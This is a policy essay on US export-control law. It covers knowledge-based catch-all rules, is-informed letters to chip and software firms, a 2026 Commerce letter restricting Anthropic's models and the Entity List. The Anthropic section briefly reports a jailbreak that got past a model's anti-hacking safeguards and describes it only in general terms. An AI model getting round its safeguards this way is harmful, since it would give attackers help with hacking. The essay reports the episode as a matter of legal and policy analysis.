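In October 1995 the Clinton administration loosened controls on powerful computers and made the rules depend much more on the buyer. *Export Controls* (Johnson 1997), testimony for Congress's audit office, describes the rules for Russia. The government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters needed a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers or buyers involved in weapons proliferation, and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. For computers between those speeds, the exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had. The nuclear catch-all also applied at any speed if the exporter knew the computer would help with nuclear explosives.

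Russia had just signed a treaty banning nuclear tests and wanted computers to simulate the tests. On January 13, 1997, its atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that it had acquired five American machines, according to *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997). Silicon Graphics had sold four of them for $650,000 without a license. The buyer was the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, better known as Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories.

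Silicon Graphics had asked some questions. It reported that the institute had promised to use the computers to model the atmosphere and radioactive pollution of water, and to study the safety of nuclear power plants (Silicon Graphics, 1997). The company had also checked the government's Denied Parties List and not found the institute. A Commerce spokesperson told Diamond that checking the list was necessary but not enough, and that a company that wasn't sure should have called.

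The company's head told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that it did not know the institute was Chelyabinsk-70 under a new name. This is possible, but the order should have prompted questions, because a physics institute that studies radioactive pollution and reactor safety is plausibly connected to nuclear work. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* notes that a 1995 guide for American exporters had already identified Chelyabinsk as a place that developed nuclear weapons. Silicon Graphics conceded in its statement that it had made errors of judgment by "not asking the right questions", but maintained that it had obeyed the law.

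It later pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to a $1 million criminal fine, according to BIS. It also agreed to a $182,000 civil penalty, which covered some unrelated violations. BIS denied it export privileges to Russia for three years but suspended the denial on condition of good behavior.

IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, knew much more. According to USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), a reprint of the Justice Department's announcement, the subsidiary began negotiating in early 1995 with the agent of Arzamas-16, another nuclear weapons laboratory. It knew that the laboratory worked on nuclear explosives. In February 1996 IBM applied to the Commerce Department for a license to sell the laboratory a computer. IBM also needed a German license because it planned to ship from Germany, and the German government refused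 in May.

That month the subsidiary began talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the agent, about a network of smaller computers. It arranged for employees of Arzamas-16 to visit a Japanese government facility and see a similar network at work. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million, knowing they were for Arzamas-16. A truck took them there in early October. About two weeks later, Commerce told IBM it would not grant the original license at that time.

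In November an employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 computers, and Ofort ordered another one, worth about $600,000 including its equipment. That computer left the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 in February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's press conference.

The subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. It admitted that it had "reason to believe", in the language of the nuclear catch-all, that the laboratory would use the computers in work on nuclear explosives. It paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million and the maximum civil penalty of $171,000, and received a suspended two-year denial of export privileges. Russia kept the computers. According to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research. Physics Today reported that officials found no evidence that IBM's American executives knew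 of the shipments.

### Cadence and the university with two names

Cadence makes tools for designing and testing chips. Its customers in China included the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to the Chinese military leadership. On February 18, 2015, the Commerce Department put NUDT on the Entity List for using American parts in supercomputers that the department believed supported nuclear weapons simulations. The same day, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to NUDT would now need a license.

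Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was the university under another name. Cadence's records listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the university's campus included 54 Deya Road. In its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Cadence admitted that employees of the subsidiary knew CSCC was the university. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

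Evidence appeared throughout Cadence's files. Employees emailed software license keys to professors at university addresses. Technicians installed hardware on the campus, which they knew was a military site, at addresses that didn't match the purchase orders. Some contracts named the university as the customer. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email that linked CSCC to the People's Liberation Army and resend it without the reference. Until that year, one export control officer ran compliance for the whole company.

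In mid-2020 BIS changed its rules on military customers, and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed their Chinese accounts. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but they found the university's email addresses in Cadence's database. Cadence ended the relationship that September. By then the company had made at least 56 illegal exports, worth $45.3 million, including 22 loans of hardware. Many of the items were low-level goods and some were on no control list, but they needed a license because of who the customer was.

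Cadence then made things worse by letting CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with close ties to the university. Cadence first questioned Phytium, which confirmed that its products were not for military use, promised to keep listed organizations away from the tools and gave addresses that Cadence could verify. But in October 2020 the head of CSCC had complained to a senior Cadence executive about the suspension and written that CSCC "is effectively" Phytium. The message circulated among other senior executives. Cadence still transferred software and technology to Phytium until February 2021, knowing that the earlier sales had broken the law.

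In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, with a $72.5 million fine, forfeiture of $45.3 million, and three years of probation. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95 million, and prosecutors credited some of the money paid to BIS against the criminal fine. Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Design Admits to Illegally Supplying China, Pays Fine* (2025) reported that settling both cases cost the company $140.6 million.

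### Should the law depend on what sellers know?

In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment considered whether to abolish the tests that make a license depend on what an exporter "knows, is informed, or has reason to know". Exporters complained that the tests turned companies into intelligence services. They also argued that the tests were unfair, because they exposed honest companies to liability while criminal ones didn't apply for licenses. Many honest exporters didn't apply either, because they had never heard of the tests, and they took business from the companies that did. The government also warned some exporters about a bad customer and left others free to sell to it.

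The National Association of Manufacturers proposed replacing the tests with a single published list of every product, country and end user that required a license. A seller could look up the customer and get a definite answer. The Office of Technology Assessment saw attractions in this, since other governments could use the list too. But publishing the list could tip off suspect buyers and harm a company the government had wrongly suspected.

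Defenders of the knowledge test replied that without it, sellers could too easily ignore warning signs. The seller meets the customer, takes the order and often installs the equipment, while officials may never hear of the sale. Defenders also thought exporters exaggerated the burden, because courts had not generally allowed unreasonable readings of "reason to know". As of 1994, no company seemed to have been penalized for failing to apply for a license when it should have known about a banned project.

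The Silicon Graphics sale is the manufacturers' best evidence. The company checked a list, and probably wouldn't have made the sale if the right name had been on it. The company also saw little of its customer. It told the Wisconsin Project that it had shipped the machines through a distributor in Moscow, and a seller that works through distributors may know little more about the end user than the government does. The fairness complaint also holds up. Convex, another American computer maker, reportedly applied for a license to sell to the Russian laboratories and got its application back without approval, while Silicon Graphics made its sale without applying.

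In the IBM case, by contrast, no list could have told the Moscow subsidiary anything about Arzamas-16 that it didn't already know, and its guilty plea rested on what it had reason to believe. Germany had apparently been ready to accept a narrower rule in Europe, one that depended only on government warnings. Under that rule, the subsidiary could have argued that nobody in Washington had warned it about the 16 smaller computers, which reached the laboratory before Commerce answered the application for the large one.

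The Cadence case is even stronger evidence, because the government had already done what the manufacturers asked and published the university's name. Cadence's staff heard about it that day. The university kept buying under another name, CSCC, and Cadence's own employees were best placed to connect the two names. BIS formally warned Cadence about CSCC in November 2021, more than a year after the company had stopped supplying it.

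But the knowledge test didn't stop those sales either. For more than five years, the people who knew about CSCC kept it from the people who could have ended the business. Commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of one account executive's pay in 2020. For three more senior sales managers the share was under 1.5 percent, so commissions can't be the only reason people kept quiet. Still, an employee who reports a suspicion may be sure to lose a commission, while any fine is uncertain and falls mainly on the company.

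Companies have a similar incentive. Cadence's settlements cost about three times the value of its illegal exports, and the IBM subsidiary paid about four times the value of its sales to Russia. Penalties of that size should deter a company that expects to be caught. But the sales to Russia became public because the buyer boasted about them.

The definition of knowledge is supposed to keep exporters from benefiting by not looking. It treats willful avoidance of facts as evidence of awareness. This works against a manager who tells his staff to stop writing things down, but less well against a company that has one compliance officer and never compares its customer database with the Entity List, because prosecutors would have to show that the company stayed ignorant on purpose. The 1993 guidance left the same gap, since sellers had no duty to ask unless they saw a red flag, and they would see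 few if they collected little information.

The May 2025 guidance narrows that gap for AI chips by advising sellers to collect ownership records and attestations from every new customer, even when nothing looks wrong. It resembles a compromise that the Office of Technology Assessment discussed in 1994, under which exporters would have had to know their customers only for a separate list of significant products. This is reasonable for a chip seller, which has fewer customers than a pump maker and receives far more money per order. But the seller also has to check the documents against what else it knows. Cadence had Phytium's written assurances on file, along with a message from CSCC's own head that should have made it doubt them.

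## Letters that tell one company it needs a license

A seller that doesn't know where its goods will end up usually doesn't break a catch-all rule. But the government may know more than the seller, perhaps because an intelligence agency has read the customer's emails. BIS can then send the seller an is-informed letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a license. The name comes from the words "know or are informed" in the 1991 catch-all rules.

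### How a letter works

Before sending a letter, government officials must find an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will reach a forbidden use or user. The regulations don't define "unacceptable" or set a standard of proof. Officials may act on secret intelligence about one customer, or because they have decided that a product is too useful to a rival's military.

Officials then choose a section of part 744 to act under. Many of its sections have a paragraph allowing such notices, and the wording has hardly changed since the controls were mainly about weapons. Under the 2001 text of the nuclear section, BIS, then called BXA, could already inform an exporter of an unacceptable risk that goods would go to nuclear work. The power now comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections after it, the Commerce Secretary maintains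 processes for telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (section 744.21 of the EAR) sets out the procedure for notifying a company that it needs a license. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give the notice or direct someone else to give it. The notice can be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. Adding a customer to the public list of military end users, by contrast, requires a decision from a committee that includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the customer can ask the committee to remove it from the list.

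The letter specifies which exports need a license and can take effect immediately. The company may apply for a license, but BIS reviews applications for exports to military customers in China under a presumption of denial. The regulation sets no expiry date, so a letter lasts until BIS withdraws it, replaces it, or publishes a rule that makes it unnecessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, often as precursors to public restrictions.

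Recipients have little formal recourse. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the general law that requires agencies to publish proposed rules for comment and lets courts review their decisions. A company can still sue, arguing that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but such cases are harder to win.

### What the government no longer has to prove

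Suppose an American company sells 10,000 chips that fall below the control list's thresholds to an internet company in Shanghai, and investigators later find them in a military laboratory. Without a letter telling the seller it needed a license, prosecutors have to prove what the seller knew about the laboratory. In the Cadence case, they had to piece together years of internal emails to prove what the company knew.

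If BIS had sent the seller a letter covering those chips, prosecutors would need to show that the seller received the letter and shipped the chips without a license. They wouldn't have to prove that the chips reached a laboratory, because the seller would have broken the rule even if the internet company had used every chip to recommend videos. A criminal conviction would still require proof that the seller acted willfully, but a company that ignored a signed letter would have trouble denying that.

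A letter can also rest on a smaller chance of misuse than the "high probability" in the knowledge test. Officials could call a one-in-twenty chance unacceptable if the harm would be grave enough. Letters can cover more goods too, since the knowledge test for China in section 744.21 applies only to items on a special list, while BIS can send a letter about "any item".

The main weakness of a letter is that it binds only the company that receives it. A rival with a similar chip and a reseller in Singapore that stocks the recipient's chips are still under the knowledge test. Even without a letter, they need a license if they know about a forbidden use, but the government must prove that they knew.

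### The chip letters of 2022 and 2025

On August 26, 2022, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license, "effective immediately", to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the company's statement. According to Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government was concerned about military use. The requirement also covered future chips that roughly matched the A100 in both computing speed and communication between chips.

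Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales that quarter. Fortune (2022) reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, had also disclosed new restrictions, though AMD did not expect a material loss. The public learned of these private notices within a week because listed companies have to tell investors about large risks to their business.

Nvidia was also developing the H100 partly in China, so the notice threatened that work. By September 1 the government had authorized the transfers it needed, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022), and had let Nvidia keep supporting American customers of the A100 until March 2023. A draft rule would have let Nvidia point out the problem beforehand.

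Six weeks after the notice, BIS published the October 2022 rule, which extended the license requirement to every seller. A letter is easiest to defend when it restricts sales shortly before a general rule does, as here. If BIS had announced the rule first and let it take effect later, Chinese buyers could have stockpiled chips in the meantime.

The 2025 letters led less directly to a rule. On April 9, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export its downgraded H20 chip to China. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered and might not be able to sell. AMD estimated that the same restriction on its MI308 chip could cost it up to $800 million.

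Nvidia reported that the government was worried about H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS already required a license for chips that a seller knew were going into one. The Institute for Progress argued that the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s in a training facility, "very likely in breach" of that rule. But to hold Nvidia responsible, the government would have had to show that Nvidia knew what Tencent was building. After April 9, the government only had to show that Nvidia had shipped an H20 to China without a license.

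Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the administration agreed to allow H20 and MI308 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The U.S. Code forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application, so Commerce might have had trouble writing this deal into a public rule.

In late May 2025 Commerce sent letters telling the three leading suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licenses for sales to China. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecast. Commerce lifted the restrictions in early July, after the United States and China had reached a trade truce. The timing suggests that the restrictions were at least partly a bargaining tool.

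### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it for government agencies and selected partners. Fable 5 was a version for the general public, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking.

A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

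Three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, except for permanent residents. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

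Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included.

The government and Anthropic described the danger very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, was serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

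According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

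On June 26 Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for a limited release. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to those organizations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Modern Action's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*, a summary of press reports, says the list covered more than 100 companies and agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

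He withdrew the June 12 controls on both models on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. "Now" implies that something had changed, but the public record isn't clear about what Anthropic fixed, if anything. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government forced Anthropic to fix a dangerous product or dropped a control it should never have imposed.

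### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and the user receives text. The user never gets the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy, so it is doubtful that anyone has exported the model.

The EAR treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, this "deemed export" counts as sending it to the engineer's home country. This applies only if the company actually releases the technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

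BIS had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. They were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill that January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. (The same question arises for rented AI chips, which a later section covers.)

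Foreign employees who handle the weights are a clearer case, and Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law. But a control limited to weights wouldn't have applied to Fable's ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein also offers an argument that would help the government. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If Fable writes a working attack program for a user in Moscow, that program might qualify as technology, and it would plainly have left the country. This seems a better argument than one based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The Harvard essay points out that giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though skilled programmers can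 often reconstruct the source code from it.

Lutnick's letter named the two models but didn't specify any kind of answer, or the controlled items that answers might help someone develop. The argument about outputs better supports a ban on giving foreigners attack code than a ban that also stops them from using Fable to plan a holiday. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two uses, and the parties disagreed about whether they could.

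Lutnick may not have meant the letter to cover remote use. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds the letter unclear on this point, since it defined the export as "sending or taking" the model out of the country. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. But a company with 90 minutes and the threat of prosecution was unlikely to assume that remote use was still allowed. The June 26 letter also fits the broader reading, because it allowed "exports" of Mythos 5 to outside organizations, which makes most sense if exporting the model includes letting someone use it.

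The order's scope also doesn't match the rule Lutnick relied on. Section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations restricts exports for military intelligence services in China, Russia and a handful of other countries, but his order covered all foreigners, even a nurse in Norway. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Oslo, and the section does cover diversion. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

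Lutnick's other authority was a part of the 2018 act on emerging technologies. The U.S. Code lets Commerce impose interim controls on such technologies "by informing a person that a license is required". But the power applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Commerce asked for comments in 2018 on controlling AI, among many other fields. It would be a stretch to treat that as notice about two models that came out eight years later.

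The same part of the act bars Commerce from controlling technology that sanctions law exempts, and sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay describes the EAR as lacking this exemption, which seems to overlook the 2018 act. It is harder to say whether a model's answers are informational materials. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, raised that question in a lawsuit on June 23. A week later Lutnick withdrew the order the company wanted the court to block.

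### Speed, secrecy and rivals

Six days after the Anthropic letter, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

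Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter went through no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said BIS consults other departments on licenses but doesn't necessarily do so on such letters. He also said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

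Kessler may be right about the review. The 2018 act tells the Secretary to consult State, Defense and Energy in setting up the process for informing companies, and Kessler can read that as requiring consultation on the process but not on each letter. The result is still odd, because Commerce could impose the worldwide requirement alone, while officials from several departments would normally have reviewed an application from Anthropic to serve one bank in Canada.

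The best argument for letters is speed. A method for getting around a model's safeguards can spread in hours, and no agency can draft a rule that fast. Secrecy can also be useful, since an explanation might reveal an intelligence source or the jailbreak itself.

But BIS can also act quickly in public. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips took effect the day it was published, and BIS is taking comments for 60 days afterward. Such a rule takes time to draft, so it can't replace a letter in the first week of an emergency, but it could replace one soon afterward, as the October 2022 rule did for chips. The letters don't stay secret for long either. Nvidia disclosed both of its notices within a week, and Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter after four days. The main thing that stays hidden is the government's reasoning, which rivals would need in order to know whether they will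 get letters too.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained at the hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Restricting one company but not its competitors can also defeat the purpose of a control. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a foreign hacker who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could have switched to OpenAI's model that evening. Commerce may have had evidence that Fable was more dangerous, but it did not publish any.

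Some critics suspected that the June letter came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind it. These facts don't show that Lutnick's worry was insincere, and OpenAI was under pressure too. On June 26 it began releasing its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though there was no public sign that it had received a letter.

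Several proposed remedies would let the government keep its power to act fast. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for licensing the most advanced models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials use blunt tools because they have no standard way to evaluate models and no proportionate remedies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put the models in the control list's temporary category for new items and publish technical thresholds, so that every developer could see whether its model was covered.

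Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to an executive order from early June that lets developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

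## Naming end users: the Entity List and its subsidiaries problem

BIS can warn one company about a customer by letter, or warn every exporter at once by adding the customer to the Entity List, a supplement to part 744. The list names foreign organizations, and a few individuals, that may not receive specified items without a license.

### How the list began

The Entity List began on February 3, 1997, with one entry, Ben Gurion University in Israel. In the rule *Entity List* (1997), the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) told exporters that they needed a license to ship the university computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The 1995 computer rules had left exporters to determine what kind of buyer they had for computers in that range, but the government now made that determination for this university.

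The agency acted under the same authority it uses to issue the letters. The regulations let it inform exporters of a license requirement either individually or by amending the regulations, and in the new paragraph it wrote that "exporters are hereby informed".

The first entry on the Entity List came three weeks after Russia's atomic energy minister boasted about his American computers. On June 30 the Bureau of Export Administration added the two Russian laboratories that had bought them, along with nuclear organizations in China, India, Pakistan and Israel. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) also listed Chelyabinsk-70's other names, including the institute name that Silicon Graphics had failed to find on an older blacklist. The entry covered any other body tied to the atomic energy ministry in the towns of Snezhinsk and Kremlev, so it would automatically include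 any new institute the ministry opened there, whatever its name.

By October 1997 the Entity List had 11 entries. *The Entity List* (1997), a government notice reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the list as an outgrowth of the 1990 Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. The government could list an organization whose main work was unrelated to weapons if it saw an unacceptable risk that goods would end up in a weapons program. It also warned exporters that the list was "not comprehensive" and that they still had to look into their customers. An organization might be missing from the list only because the government had not yet identified it.

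### How a name gets on and off

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury take part. Under the standard set out in BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organization has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is stricter than the "unacceptable risk" standard for a letter, because officials must be able to point to facts. But the facts can be secret, and an organization can be listed for the risk it poses before it has done anything.

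The committee adds a name by majority vote and removes or changes one only by unanimous vote. If four departments vote, three can list a company over the objection of the fourth, and any one of the four can then block its removal.

Each entry gives the organization's names and addresses, the items that need a license, and the licensing policy. The items can be limited to a single category, such as computers in Ben Gurion's entry. Most of the entries discussed below cover everything subject to the EAR, which includes ordinary American goods that are not on any control list. An exporter would need a license to send even a desk lamp to a laboratory listed this way. The requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, the end user or a middleman.

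BIS gives no advance notice before adding a company to the Entity List. In 2015 it explained that a company with advance notice could speed up its orders, change its address or set up new names to buy under. Goods already on their way to the customer at the time of the listing can usually still be delivered.

A listed party can ask the committee to remove it. The 2015 rule removed SATCO GmbH, supposedly a company in Bremen, which BIS had listed in December 2013 as part of a ring that supplied American goods in violation of sanctions. The request came from an unrelated company with the same name, which was losing business because of the listing and had spent 14 months explaining to suppliers that it was a different SATCO. BIS found that no SATCO legally existed in Bremen and had no evidence that the ring had used the name since the listing.

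### From nuclear simulations to AI chips

The same 2015 rule added the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which Cadence went on supplying under another name. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The government believed both machines served "nuclear explosive activities", the use that the nuclear catch-all forbids.

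Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, ran on Intel processors, and Intel now needed a license to supply more of them. BIS promised to review license applications for the four Chinese organizations case by case, so approval was possible in principle.

This case involved weapons, but the law no longer required that for a listing. The committee acted under section 744.11, which covers anything contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The same day, it used the same section to list seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, including a tire trader, for supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group.

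The next large computing case relied much less on nuclear weapons. In June 2019 the committee listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) says that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users of its computers, and that the Wuxi institute belonged to a research arm of the Chinese military's General Staff. With NUDT, they were leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. BIS did not accuse Sugon or the Wuxi institute of nuclear work. It also described the 2015 case more broadly than it had at the time, as involving "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities".

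In April 2021 BIS added four more national supercomputing centers and three chip companies, including Phytium, which Cadence had stopped supplying only two months earlier. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for all seven, that they had bought American goods for work that supported China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs. The document doesn't specify which of these applied to each entity, such as the supercomputing center in Jinan, or whether any of the seven cases involved nuclear weapons.

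The larger change came in October 2023, when the committee listed 13 companies belonging to or associated with Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of AI chips. According to BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023), the companies were developing advanced chips, which can provide AI capabilities that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. BIS mentioned no military customer or weapons project. It objected to the chips because of what someone might do with them, whereas in 2015 it had objected to what particular supercomputers were doing.

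This makes removal harder to imagine. A university could, in principle, stop simulating warheads and ask the committee to reconsider, but an AI chip designer would have to give up its business. The listing makes more sense as an addition to the October 2022 chip controls. If the United States won't sell China advanced AI chips, it has an obvious reason not to help Chinese companies make their own. BIS also gave the 13 companies a special footnote, covered in a later section, that extends the license requirement to some foreign-made goods.

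BIS added companies in 2025 for both old and new reasons. In January, a Federal Register notice added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, and related companies. In March, BIS listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese server and cloud company, for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. It listed other server companies for working on exascale machines and for providing manufacturing capacity to Sugon, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025).

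The March group also included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that the academy was listed for its work on AI models and advanced computing chips. Developing advanced AI had therefore become a ground for listing, in addition to military supercomputers.

### Why a name is easy to escape

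NUDT shows how easily a listed buyer can use another name. After the 2015 listing, it bought goods as Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses that weren't on the list. BIS added the alias and the addresses in June 2019, more than four years later. The rule's explanatory text twice misspelled "Keji" as "Kei", the kind of variation that screening software has to handle. BIS also missed Central South CAD Center, the name under which NUDT was buying from Cadence. Three of the new addresses were on Deya Road in Changsha, but the update did not include number 54, the campus address that resembled the one in Cadence's records. Cadence kept selling to the center for another 15 months.

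Subsidiaries were a bigger gap than aliases. Supplying a listed organization under an alias is illegal, because it is the same organization. But until September 2025, BIS applied what it called the "legally distinct" standard to subsidiaries and branches. A listing covered a company's branches in the same country, whatever they called themselves, but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal person, even if the listed company owned all of it.

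BIS could list subsidiaries one at a time, and sometimes did so when it listed the parent. In 2019 it listed Sugon together with Higon, a chip company in which Sugon had a majority stake, and two companies in which Higon had a stake. The only reason BIS gave for listing Higon and the other two was that it thought their ownership created a significant risk.

BIS was slower to list Inspur's subsidiaries, adding six of them two years after it listed Inspur Group in 2023. Sinocism's *US closes some tech export control* asked why the Biden administration had refused to close such well-known loopholes. It also described Nettrix, one of the server companies in the March 2025 group, as effectively a cutout for Sugon, meaning a company that buys for another that can't. Tom's Hardware reports that Nettrix and three other companies had supplied Sugon with Intel and Nvidia hardware and Microsoft software.

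Even before BIS listed Nettrix, an exporter needed a license if it knew its servers would go on to Sugon, but the government would have had to prove that the exporter knew.

### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically extended the restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies in which they hold at least 50 percent. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long applied it to companies owned by sanctioned people. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on the separate military end-user list and by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

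BIS admitted that it "frequently" published rules to add affiliates of listed companies one by one, and the listed companies could then create more. Under the Affiliates Rule, exports to a new subsidiary need a license from the day it exists, even if BIS doesn't know about it.

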